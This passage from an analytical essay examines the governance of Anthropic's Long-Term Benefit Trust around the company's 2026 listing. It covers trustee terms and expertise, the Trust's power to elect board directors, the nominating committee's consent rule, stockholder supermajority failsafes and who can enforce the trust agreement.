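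Longer terms would also make a careless trustee harder to replace. A single five-year term, with one seat opening each year, might be a reasonable compromise. A trustee could not hope for renewal or fear losing it, and replacing a majority of the Trust would take at least three years unless trustees resigned. The trustees would then need a way to remove a colleague who stopped doing the work, preferably on published grounds and by a vote of all the others.

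Short terms do little to help if the trustees as a group stop paying attention, which is the failure that should worry outsiders most. Peer review works when most of the trustees are diligent. If they are all too busy or too fond of the company, they can renew one another every year, and no member of the public can replace any of them.

### The dispute over expertise

In October 2026 Anthropic told investors that it intended the trustees to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". None of the four trustees in office that month had built a career in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. This gives some support to thezvi's view that the Trust is not an AI safety body.

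Critics say that people who understood AI safety left the Trust and were replaced by specialists in other subjects. This is clearly true of Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It is less clear of the other original trustees. Matheny's organisation works on AI policy, and Robinson went on to lead a group in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a threat to humanity's survival, but neither was a technical researcher. Bahl and Shah came from global health. Christiano was therefore the original Trust's only technical specialist in AI safety. Two and a half years after he left, the Trust had not appointed another.

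Anthropic and the trustees have given reasons for each newcomer:

- **Fontaine** had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Shah said that his experience would help as AI increasingly affected global security, and Dario Amodei connected the choice to keeping democratic countries ahead in responsible AI development.
- **Cuéllar** had been a judge and had served in three presidential administrations. Shah argued that AI was becoming a factor in competition between countries and that the Trust needed people who understood law and international affairs.
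- **Bernanke** had studied financial crises and then managed one. Anthropic expected him to help it understand what AI would do to workers and economies, and Shah also cited his independence.
- **Stubbs** had helped to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence against the prevailing opinion in his field, while Shah pointed to his experience of running large scientific projects.

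Anthropic argues that advanced AI will affect far more than technology, so the Trust needs a wide range of knowledge. Some of the trustees also know more about AI than their professions suggest. Cuéllar had co-led a California working group on the most advanced AI models, though for only seven months. Stubbs has written about whether scientists can reproduce results obtained with AI, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence and technology. These qualifications are useful, but they are not closely related to judging whether a company has tested a dangerous model properly.

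The trustees' most important power is to choose directors, which calls for good judgement of people and the courage to replace them. A former central banker may be better at that than a machine learning researcher. But to know when a director has failed, a trustee has to recognise a bad decision about safety, and the evidence may lie in technical test results. Trustees who can't interpret those results must rely on someone who can, and the most readily available experts work for Anthropic. The board may also lack this expertise. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, its safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official.

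Expertise can also conflict with independence. AI safety was a small field when Anthropic set up the Trust, and its specialists tended to know each other. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, as had Anthropic's founders. In December 2023 TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that Anthropic's leadership was close to effective altruism and that at least two trustees, Christiano and Robinson, had connections to the movement. Bernanke and Stubbs made their reputations in other fields, long before Anthropic existed, and depend less on its founders' good opinion. As the trustees changed, the Trust probably became somewhat more independent of management but lost some technical knowledge.

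The Trust doesn't have to make the same choice for all five seats. The trustees could give the vacant seat to an academic or former government researcher who has tested advanced AI models and has never worked for Anthropic or its founders. That person could explain the technical evidence to the other four, and the Trust would again match the description Anthropic gave to investors.

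## How many directors the Trust can elect and remove

Under the structure Anthropic adopted for its listing, the trustees can elect and remove three of the company's seven directors on their own. They also nominate a fourth, which they need for a majority, but nobody can take or lose that seat without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Before the listing, the trustees could choose all four.

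### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic planned to transfer control of the board to the Trust in stages. In its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic tied the stages to dates and to the amount of money it had raised, and promised that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years regardless. In December 2023, a spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust elected one of five directors and would eventually elect three.

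The charter set the last stage to begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader quoted this clause in the discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman. The funding condition was met first. TIME reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the past year. If all of it counted and the board made its determination promptly, the trustees could elect three of five directors by about the end of January 2025. They may have had to wait longer, because the charter has its own definition of funds raised, and press totals can include money investors have promised but not yet paid.

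| Seat | When the trustees could fill it | Whom they elected | When that person joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | By December 2023 | Jay Kreps | About May 2024 |
| Second | No later than the third | Reed Hastings | May 2025 |
| Third | Probably by early 2025 | Chris Liddell | After Hastings and before Narasimhan |
| Fourth | Once the board had grown to seven seats | Vas Narasimhan | By May 2026 |
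| Kreps's old seat | From 22 May 2026 | Nobody by 7 October 2026 | |

One of the five seats was empty for part of 2024, when an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* listed only four directors. Hastings filled it in May 2025, but the trustees had by then chosen only two of the five directors. The others were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, and the trustees would have had to replace one of them to have chosen three. Instead, the board grew to six directors when Liddell joined, according to Anthropic, and to seven when Narasimhan joined.

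Critics on the forum LessWrong called the appointments late. A defender replied that the charter set the earliest date the trustees could act, not a deadline, and that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. That is a good answer for the first seat. The trustees had elected four of seven directors by May 2026, a year before Anthropic's outer deadline. But this majority lasted only from Narasimhan's appointment until Kreps resigned on 22 May. Kreps's seat stayed empty for at least four and a half months, and loops urged the trustees to fill it promptly.

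The trustees mostly chose experienced executives. Hastings had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft and had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). According to Anthropic, Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry that must show regulators evidence of safety before selling a product.

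Anthropic has explained little about who elected each director. When it announced Liddell's appointment, for example, it did not say who had elected him. By ruling out the other seats, loops worked out that it must have been the Trust. Anthropic could easily publish this information for every director.

### The board before the listing

loops describes the board under the charter in force in early October 2026:

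- Holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei.
- Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that investors in private companies usually receive, elected Razavi.
- The Trust elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and had the right to fill the vacant seat.

The chief executive had a second vote in a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Seven directors cannot tie unless one abstains. If six vote, the three elected by the Trust could vote against the three elected by other stockholders, and with Dario Amodei's second vote his side would win 4–3.

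So from 22 May until at least 7 October 2026, the Trust's directors lacked a majority and could not win a vote that the other three opposed. During that period, Anthropic was preparing its listing and redesigning its voting structure. There is no sign that the board ever split this way, and the trustees could have gained a majority at any time by electing another director.

According to loops, earlier versions of the charter protected investors by requiring either their director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions, which were listed in a private agreement. The Trust's directors would have fallen one vote short of 61% with either three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%).

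This rule was no longer in the charter by October 2026. The investors' director still had a role in protecting preferred stockholders when the company issued certain new shares, and loops thought the private agreement probably gave that director other powers. The charter also referred to a voting agreement that the Trust seems to have signed. The text of that agreement was private too, and loops warned that it might require the trustees to fill seats in particular ways.

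### The seventh seat

Published accounts of the board seem to contradict each other. Bilanz reported on 22 October 2026 that the Trust chose four of the seven directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, which appeared in November shortly before the listing, says that the Trust elects three directors directly and other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but that director cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the nominating committee, which La Nación expects the founders to control.

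The two accounts probably describe different versions of the structure. Bilanz published its article four days before Anthropic made its registration statement public, and the figure of four matches the older charter that loops had read. La Nación described that filing. thezvi, who read the same filing closely, also wrote that the Class T directors would be a majority of the board "except one of those seats is trickier".

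There are therefore still four Class T directors, but the trustees can elect and remove only three of them on their own. This would explain why Anthropic wrote in the filing that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" Class T directors. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, also reports that Class T directors account for a majority of the board's authorised seats. It does not mention the committee's consent, so anyone relying on the consent rule should confirm it in the charter filed with the final prospectus.

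Authorised seats include empty ones. The Trust had the right to fill a majority of the authorised seats throughout the summer of 2026, but the directors it had elected were half of those in office.

Neither side can choose the seventh director alone. The trustees make the nomination, so the founders cannot install a loyal colleague against the trustees' wishes. But the committee can reject candidates until the trustees nominate someone the founders like. The rule on removal may matter even more, because directors have a reason to listen to the trustees if the trustees can dismiss them. The seventh director can disappoint the trustees and keep the seat as long as the committee is content.

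There is a reasonable case for such a seat. Without the consent rule, three trustees could replace a majority of the board of a company worth $1.5 trillion, assuming a simple majority of the Trust can decide. A director whom neither side can dismiss alone may also be freer to judge each question on its merits. But this argument holds only if the committee considers candidates fairly, which an independent committee would be more likely to do than one the founders control.

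### The nominating committee and Nasdaq's exemption

A nominating committee looks for candidates for a company's board. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this work, so that executives do not pick the people who will oversee them. It exempts controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company also does not need a majority of independent directors or an independent pay committee, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

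Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, KSL reported. She also chairs the board, according to Financial Express. She therefore helps choose the directors who oversee both her and her brother, the chief executive, to whom she reports.

The reason for the exemption applies poorly to Anthropic. Someone who controls most of the votes for directors can normally protect their own interests without an independent committee. But at Anthropic, the Trust's right to elect a majority of directors allows an executive to sit on the committee, and the committee can then reject the director who would complete that majority.

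Nasdaq does not require a controlled company to use the exemption, so Anthropic could appoint only independent directors to the committee, such as Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. The consent rule would then do the trustees little harm. A board usually appoints its committees by majority vote, so the seventh director might be able to help the Trust's three directors change the committee's membership, unless the charter or bylaws reserve seats on it for the founders.

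### Counting the votes

If the three directors elected by the Trust alone proposed, for example, delaying a product, and the three elected by other stockholders opposed it, the outcome would depend on the seventh director, and perhaps on whether the chief executive still has a second vote.

| Seventh seat | Votes for and against | Result without a second vote for the chief executive | Result with one |
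|---|---|---|---|
| Filled by someone who supports the proposal | 4–3 | Passes | Passes |
| Vacant | 3–3 | Fails | Fails, 3–4 |
| Filled by someone who sides with management | 3–4 | Fails | Fails |

The trustees' side wins only in the first case. In the third, the trustees could once have replaced the seventh director and tried again, but now they would need the committee's consent.

It is unclear whether the chief executive kept the tie-breaking vote after the listing. The charter that loops read included it, but loops expected Anthropic to amend that charter again before the offering closed. La Nación, KSL and Libnanews describe the new structure without mentioning the chief executive's tie-break. La Nación calls the seventh director's vote "potentially tie-breaking", but that would be true whether or not the chief executive also had a second vote. The final charter should show whether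 the tie-break remains.

When the seventh seat is vacant, the tie-break matters for proposals from management. Suppose the founders want to merge with another company, which requires the board's approval, and the vote is 3–3. The Trust's three directors can block the merger unless the chief executive can approve it by breaking the tie. A proposal from the Trust's directors fails with or without the tie-break.

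If the tie-break survives, the founders therefore gain from keeping the seventh seat empty, and a committee they control could do so by rejecting every nominee. Anthropic could remove this incentive by suspending the tie-break whenever a Class T seat is vacant. It could also let the trustees temporarily fill any seat that has been empty for 60 days without the committee's consent.

Dario Amodei would have a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal, and under the old charter he could not use his second vote. If the seventh seat were empty and he stayed out of the meeting, the Trust's three directors could win 3–2. If he attended and cast his ordinary vote, or if a seventh director took his side in his absence, the vote would tie 3–3 and he would keep his job.

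### The limits of electing directors

A director elected by the Trust owes duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, and must balance the same three interests as everyone else on the board. The trustees can explain what they want, but they cannot give the director orders, and a director who simply obeyed them would be neglecting the job. KSL reports that the public benefit provisions would bind the directors even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share.

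The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, and a spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the same was true of every other employee. Trustees who had lost confidence in the chief executive would have to act through the board:

1. They would ask the three directors whom they control to support a change.
2. They would replace any of the three who refused.
3. Someone would have to win over a fourth director, unless the chief executive stayed out of a vote held while the seventh seat was vacant.
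4. The board would vote.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to make the effort to remove them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". The consent rule makes his second point especially important, since the trustees can replace three directors and still lose every board vote.

Three seats are still worth having, because directors have a legal right to inspect the company's records for purposes related to their role, and three of them can press for discussion, record their objections or resign publicly. Management would probably prefer to avoid a public dispute with directors, so the trustees may have some influence without removing anyone. Directors may also feel some loyalty to the people who chose them. TheWrap expected that the Trust's directors would not easily forget who had nominated them and why.

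This influence works best against a plan the founders already have doubts about. If they are determined and the seventh director agrees with them, the trustees have no further vote.

### Notice of major actions

loops presumes that the right to advance notice in the old charter gives the trustees time to stop an action through their directors. It is a useful right, because trustees who work outside the company might otherwise learn of a plan only after it was complete.

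Bilanz goes further and describes the Trust as able to block important company decisions, which, taken literally, would be a veto. Other accounts don't support this, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the Trust as exercising its authority by choosing directors. Bilanz may mean that the trustees can block a decision if enough directors agree with them. Alternatively, the Trust's rules, which Bilanz describes as undisclosed, may contain a veto.

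The old charter gave the trustees one clear veto. Anthropic could not convert the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares without their consent. This veto protected the Trust's own powers but gave the trustees no say over the release or sale of a model.

The right to notice is more useful the longer the notice is. Suppose Anthropic told the trustees 30 days ahead that it would transfer a powerful model to another company, and the Trust's three directors supported the plan. The trustees would have a month to study the transfer, remove the directors and find replacements, who would then have to persuade a fourth director. The trustees may not be able to move that fast, since they left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. They could prepare by keeping a short list of people who have agreed to join the board immediately if needed.

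### The board after the founders

The balance of votes will change if most of the founders leave. Once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, another 450 days must pass before Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, according to Libnanews. The two periods total about 18 months. Class A stockholders will then elect the directors the Trust does not choose, and the Trust will keep its seats if the Class T share still exists.

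thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. That seems likely if the trustees gain full control of the seventh seat, or if an independent committee takes over the power to consent. It is less certain if executives still control the committee.

KSL reports that the board will also become staggered once the Class F share no longer exists. The directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year. A board of seven would have two groups of two and one of three. Staggered boards were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer who won every contest at one annual meeting could replace at most three of seven directors. Most large American companies have since abandoned them.

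A hostile buyer of Anthropic's Class A shares could not vote on the Class T seats, with or without staggered terms. Those terms would mainly protect the other three directors from ordinary stockholders, who would by then have the power to replace them.

The change could also weaken the Trust. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. Without an exception for Class T directors, the trustees could no longer dismiss a director for poor judgement about safety. Trustees serve one-year terms, but they might have to wait up to three years for the director's term to end.

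## Whether stockholders can change or dissolve the Trust

Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It is unclear whether stockholders still have that power after the listing. If they do, and if the majority includes the founders' Class F share, outside investors can no longer use it by themselves. The founders could use it with the support of roughly 36% to 61% of the other voting shares, depending on the size of the majority required.

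### Three ways to amend the Trust

In October 2023 Morley and colleagues described a single set of amendment rules covering the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. A change that could materially alter the Trust or its rights needed one of the following:

- the consent of the trustees and the stockholders
- the consent of the trustees and the directors, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board
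- the votes of a supermajority of stockholders, whether or not the trustees agreed

The time limit on the directors' role makes sense because, without it, trustees who choose most of the directors could enlarge their own powers with those directors' agreement, and stockholders would have no say. The limit was presumably reached by early 2025, when the trustees probably gained the right to elect three of five directors.

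The lawyers called the supermajority vote "a kind of failsafe" to protect stockholders against the trustees' actions. Investors would understandably want one, because the trustees have no money at stake and choose their own successors, and stockholders cannot vote them out. The arrangement was also new, so its designers had to expect mistakes. If every correction needed the trustees' consent, a mistake that gave them too much power might never be corrected.

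The required supermajority was due to grow over time because, according to Morley and colleagues, the company would gain experience with the Trust and would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. The trustees would therefore be easiest to override at the start, when their decisions mattered least.

Anthropic's 2023 announcement used the plural "supermajorities". This may only reflect the rising threshold, or it may mean that several classes of shares had to approve a change separately. Separate votes would give each class a veto. A group with 10% of all votes could not block a change alone under a single count with a 75% threshold, but it could if it held most of a small class that voted separately.

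The larger the majority of stockholders a failsafe requires, the less dependent on them the trustees are. At 51%, the trustees would be about as exposed as the directors of an ordinary company, while at 95% a few loyal stockholders could protect them from everyone else. In 2023 neither Anthropic nor its lawyers disclosed the threshold.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* in May 2024. He argued that the public facts were consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked.

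He first argues that outsiders who don't know how large the supermajority must be cannot tell whether the failsafe is an emergency measure or an ordinary means of control. The number of stockholders also matters. If a few large investors own most of the stock, they could reach even an 80% threshold with a few phone calls. In early 2024 the obvious candidates were Amazon and Google, which both had commercial reasons to want Anthropic's models released quickly.

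He then pointed out that stockholders might never need to hold the vote, because trustees who expect to lose their powers after an unpopular decision have a reason not to make it. In that case, the fact that nobody has ever overridden the trustees would be poor evidence of their independence.

Anthropic had not published the percentage, and he could hardly imagine how doing so would hurt the company unless the number was embarrassing. He asked Anthropic to publish the rules for changing the Trust and to commit to announcing any changes. He suggested that it could at least let an outside auditor read the trust agreement and report on it.

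Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic took public credit for the Trust while withholding the information people needed to evaluate it. He did not claim that the Trust should be as powerful as possible, and he accepted that some other group might properly have the power to intervene if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately.

The point about threats is the strongest part of this argument, because it applies even if every stockholder behaves well. But a threat has to be believable, and that again depends on how many investors it would take. Trustees would worry much more about two investors who could act tomorrow than about hundreds who would first have to agree. The inference from silence is weaker, because companies often keep agreements with investors private out of habit or at the investors' request, though habit is a poor reason to withhold a single number.

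One reader of the post thought "powerless" was much too strong and compared the Trust to an American president, who has real power even though Congress can impeach the president or override a veto. The comparison is fair only if overriding the trustees is about as hard as overriding a veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses.

The size of Amazon's and Google's investments is weak evidence about the Trust's rules. Another reader argued that the investors probably held the real power, because they would hardly have put billions of dollars into a company whose trustees could make the investment worthless. But investors often accept some risk of losing everything when the expected return is high, and Amazon and Google may also have thought that the trustees were unlikely to do anything drastic.

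### The company's reply about Amazon and Google

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, answered part of the critique in an interview with TIME later that month. He said that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they could not elect directors and their shares would not count towards a supermajority to rewrite the Trust's rules. He said the Series B shares were non-voting too. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought many of those shares before it collapsed.

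This is a good answer to the worry about Amazon and Google, but a weaker one to the wider worry about concentrated ownership, because leaving some shares out of the count gives each remaining share a larger fraction of the vote. If 40% of a company's shares have no votes, for example, people whose voting shares make up 45% of all shares have 75% of the votes. Israel did not say in the reply who held the voting shares or how many each of them had.

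After the listing, Amazon still holds 1.92 billion non-voting Class N shares and Google's parent, Alphabet, holds 1.79 billion, together about two-thirds of that class, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version before the company set its price, states that Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon and Google therefore cannot vote on ordinary matters, but unaffiliated buyers of their shares generally could.

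### What the charter showed in 2024

Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware in June 2024, and it reassured him somewhat. It contained a "Transfer Approval Threshold", apparently the level of stockholder support at which the trustees could lose control of the Class T stock. He tentatively concluded that the threshold was reasonable, but he could not tell from public information which investors held enough votes to reach it, partly because some Series C shares carried votes and others did not.

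Secondary accounts of this charter put the threshold at 75%, rising to 85% in November 2025. The figures are plausible because they fit the lawyers' description of a supermajority that grows over time. The date also fits, because TIME had reported that the trustees would be able to elect a third director, and so a majority, in November 2024, exactly one year earlier.

Still, these figures are second-hand, and a percentage alone is not enough to judge the rule, because it could apply to all voting shares together or to each class separately, and could include or exclude the founders' shares. Anthropic has also rewritten its charter since then, so the figures may not match the current rule, but they are useful for working out what a threshold of this size would mean today.

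### What the charter showed in October 2026

loops read the amended charter shortly before the listing and found no provision that would let other stockholders override the Trust. There was a way to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, but it needed the trustees' consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops therefore inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was private.

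The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the failsafe still existed. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper which held that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement, and called this a "kill switch". That suggests investors still had this power in mid-2026, unless the paper relied on the 2023 descriptions.

The 2026 reading is also hard to reconcile with the one from 2024, when the charter did seem to contain such a threshold. Anthropic may have moved the override into the trust agreement between the two readings, or the two readers may have understood similar clauses differently. Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing the amendment clause.

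Whether stockholders can change or dissolve the Trust depends partly on which document contains that power. The charter is public, and under Delaware law the board must normally approve an amendment to it before stockholders can vote. Each class of shares also gets its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights. The trustees hold the only Class T share, so they could normally block an amendment that would harm that class's rights.

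The trust agreement is a private contract. An amendment to it could replace the trustees, or require them to vote the share a certain way, without changing the charter. The Class T share would still elect the same number of directors, but somebody else would choose them. The charter's lack of an override is therefore only modest protection. As a listed company, Anthropic would probably have to tell investors about a change this important, though perhaps only afterward.

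One reader of the 2024 charter asked how stockholders could call a vote to undo the Trust once its directors controlled the board. Boards usually decide what goes before a stockholder meeting, so the Trust's directors may be able to delay the vote if the trust agreement relies on such a meeting. They could not stop stockholders from acting if the agreement lets them sign a written consent instead.

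### How the Class T share could end after the listing

According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic's October filing covered what would happen if the Class T stock ceased to exist, and Anthropic wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Libnanews reports that, under the final prospectus, the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment.

These accounts do not give the conditions. The charter filed with the final prospectus should show what ends the share and who has to agree. The Trust could lose its power in several ways, and a rule that blocks one may not block another.

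| Event | Who would have to agree | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A failsafe amendment to the trust agreement | A supermajority of stockholders | The threshold, which shares count and who can call the vote |
| A charter amendment that reduces the Class T share's rights | The board, the stockholders and normally the trustees | Any exception to the trustees' separate vote |
| Conversion into ordinary stock | In early October 2026, the trustees and a supermajority of several classes | Whether the listing charter kept this rule |
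| Transfer of the share to a new holder | Presumably the trustees | Who may receive it |
| A merger into another company | The board and a majority of the votes | Whether the trustees have a separate vote on mergers |

The merger is the least obvious of these. Delaware courts have held that a merger can remove the rights of a class of shares without a separate vote of that class, unless the charter specifically provides for one. Without such a provision, the founders and the seventh director could get rid of the Trust by approving a merger between Anthropic and an empty company with no Class T share, and the founders' 50.1% would carry the stockholder vote. Anthropic's lawyers specialise in Delaware law and have probably closed this gap. They would normally do so by giving the Class T holder a vote on harmful changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", so readers of the charter can search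 for that phrase.

The listing seems to have reduced the Trust's powers by making one of its four board seats depend on the nominating committee's consent. The trustees probably agreed to this change, since they would normally have had a vote on it and there has been no report that stockholders overrode them. They may have had good reasons, such as winning some other protection in return, but Anthropic has not explained how they approved the new structure.

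An amendment that the trustees accept can weaken the Trust as much as one they oppose. Since the listing, such an amendment may not need any outside investor's vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If stockholder approval of an amendment the trustees accept takes only an ordinary majority of the general vote, the founders' 50.1% would be enough. Four founders and three of the four trustees in office in late October could then rewrite the Trust, assuming a simple majority of the trustees can decide. Libnanews reports that some decisions inside the Founder LLC need a higher threshold, and it would help if changes to the Trust were among them.

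### How many votes the failsafe would take

How the listing affects the failsafe depends mainly on whether the Class F share counts in a failsafe vote. The share carries 50.1% of the vote only on general stockholder matters, and a vote under the trust agreement may not be one. The Trust's rules also date from 2023, before the Class F share existed, so their definition of "stockholders" might fit the new structure badly.

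Suppose the Class F share does count and the threshold is 75% of all votes. Class A holders have only 49.9%, so they cannot succeed without the Class F share. If the founders vote that share in favour, they need another 24.9 percentage points from Class A holders, which is 49.9% of the Class A votes (24.9 ÷ 49.9). With a threshold of 85%, they need 34.9 points, or 69.9% of the Class A votes.

If only Class A shares count, and not the Class F share, stockholders need 75% or 85% of the Class A votes to change the Trust.

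But the founders also own Class A shares, so they would not have to win all of these votes from other people. The size of their holding can be estimated:

1. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a blog post, puts the total at about 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering. The underwriters then bought another 147 million, according to Anthropic (2026), which makes about 13.35 billion.
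2. Amazon's and Alphabet's holdings, and the percentages that Financial Express gives for them, imply about 5.6 billion non-voting shares. That leaves about 7.7 billion Class A shares.
3. The founders held about 1.7 billion Class A shares before the offering, going by Financial Express, and sold about 24 million of them.

On these figures, the founders own about 22% of Class A. The estimate is rough because the blog is not a strong source and the founders' figures include some stock options. The next table shows what proportion of everyone else's Class A votes would be needed to change the Trust, assuming the founders vote together.

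| | 75% threshold | 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Class F counts, founders in favour | 36% | 61% |
| Class F counts, founders opposed | Impossible | Impossible |
| Class F excluded, founders in favour | 68% | 81% |
| Class F excluded, founders opposed | 96% | Impossible |

Investors have almost no chance in any of these cases if the founders unite against them. The founders' own chances vary much more. They need little more than a third of the other votes if the Class F share counts and the threshold is 75%, but four-fifths if the share is excluded and the threshold is 85%.

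Low turnout makes the difference larger. A threshold of this kind usually applies to all the votes that exist, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. Suppose holders of 70% of the other Class A shares vote. If the Class F share is included, the founders would need about 51% of the votes those holders cast to meet a 75% threshold, and 88% to meet an 85% threshold. If it is excluded, they would need 97% to meet the 75% threshold and could not meet the 85% threshold. Under these assumptions, the failsafe is realistic only if the Class F share is included.

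The founders' percentage of Class A will also fall. Freedom Bunker counts 1.77 billion employee stock options and 1.07 billion unvested stock units. If all of these became Class A shares, the founders would own about 16% of the class. Sales by Amazon and Google would reduce that further, as would the founders' gifts to charity if the votes went with the shares. If a change had to meet an 85% threshold that excluded the Class F share, the founders could no longer block it on their own once they fell below 15%. The Class F share would be unaffected because its weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

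These calculations leave out Class N and Class E shares. Class N holders may have a say if the law requires their vote on changes to the Trust, and employees who hold Class E shares may have one if such changes are among the limited matters on which those shares can vote.

### Whether the danger has moved from investors to founders

If the Class F share counts, the listing has removed the danger that most worried Stein-Perlman, because investors cannot rewrite the Trust against the founders' wishes, however much stock they buy. This protects the trustees when they and the founders favour caution but investors want faster growth.

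The trustees now have to worry mainly about the founders. These include the chief executive and the president, whom the board is supposed to oversee. If the trustees considered replacing a director to restrain the chief executive, they would know that he and three other founders could cast 50.1% of the votes for taking away the trustees' powers. The threat Stein-Perlman described would then come from management.

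The founders still need support from other stockholders, so the danger depends on what the dispute is about. If the founders wanted to give up profits for the sake of the mission and the trustees thought they were going too far, investors would probably side with the trustees. But if the trustees tried to delay a profitable model that the founders wanted to release, investors would have the same reason as the founders to remove the obstacle, and the founders might easily find 36% of the other votes. The failsafe is therefore most dangerous in a situation very close to the one Anthropic gave in 2023 to explain why it needed the Trust, in which leaders put being first to market ahead of checking for catastrophic risks.

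The founders might not use the failsafe. They created the Trust, and Anthropic has often cited it as evidence of the company's good intentions. Abolishing the Trust during a safety dispute would be a public scandal, and some customers and employees might leave. A stockholder vote would also take time, during which the trustees could replace the three directors they control. A nominating committee under the founders' control could more quietly deny the trustees a fourth vote on the board without changing any rule, so the founders may need the failsafe less than investors once did.

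Even so, nobody should have to rely on the founders' restraint. Anthropic could exclude the Class F share and the founders' shares from any vote to change the Trust without the Trust's consent. Other stockholders would keep their protection against bad trustees, but the managers whom the Trust helps oversee would not vote. The threshold would have to be realistic for a listed company, perhaps two-thirds of the votes cast by other holders. Anthropic could also delay the effect of a successful vote by six months to give the trustees time to finish dealing with an urgent safety problem. Investors could still remove trustees who had stopped doing their job.

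When the Class F share ends, Class A holders will be the only stockholders with a general vote, and a failsafe amendment will depend on them. If the stock is widely held, turnout may never reach the required 85%, which would make the Trust very hard to override. But a single buyer who acquired 85% of the shares could remove the Trust without relying on other holders to vote or waiting for a staggered board to turn over. At the offer price, 85% of today's Class A shares would cost about $540 billion.

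## Who can enforce the Trust's rules and who can see them

Anthropic and some of its long-term stockholders can go to court if the trustees break the trust agreement. Anyone with $2 million of Anthropic stock can try to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Members of the public can do neither unless they buy shares. They also could not read the trust agreement in the weeks before the listing, and it is unclear whether they can now.

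### Suing the trustees

Courts supervise a trust only when someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular case, complains. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to complain, which is why courts traditionally refused to recognise most such trusts.

Delaware solved this problem by statute. Morley and colleagues cite section 3556 of the state's trust law as allowing a trust agreement to name its own enforcers. Many other states have similar rules based on the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that lets a court appoint an enforcer if the agreement names nobody.

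Anthropic's agreement allows enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The lawyers gave neither the percentage nor the period. A holding period would keep out a hostile investor who bought shares just to sue, but it would also exclude people who first bought shares in the November offering until they had held them long enough. Press coverage of the prospectus has focused on the Trust's power over the board, so readers would need to check the final version to see whether the list of enforcers has changed.

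If the agreement refers to equity rather than votes, as the lawyers did, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet may be able to sue the trustees even though their shares don't vote on ordinary matters. Financial Express puts Amazon's stake at close to 11% and Alphabet's at nearly 10%, counting stock options and similar rights. The seven founders together own about 10%, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If the threshold were 5%, Amazon, Alphabet and the founders as a group could each probably meet it. Other investors would need about $55 billion of stock at the offer price.

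The people best placed to sue therefore have a lot of money in Anthropic, so enforcement is lopsided. If the trustees keep a careless director to avoid a quarrel with the chief executive, they may have breached their duty, but the harm falls on the public, and neither management nor investors have much reason to complain. If the trustees instead replaced a director to delay a profitable model, investors would have an obvious reason to sue.

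The enforcement clause is probably not another way for stockholders to take away the trustees' powers, though some critics suspected it was. A stockholder who sues to enforce the agreement has to convince a judge that the trustees broke it. Still, being sued is unpleasant even for people who win, and trustees may avoid decisions that would invite a lawsuit. They would worry less if Anthropic or an insurer had agreed to pay their legal costs, which is another clause to look for in the trust agreement.

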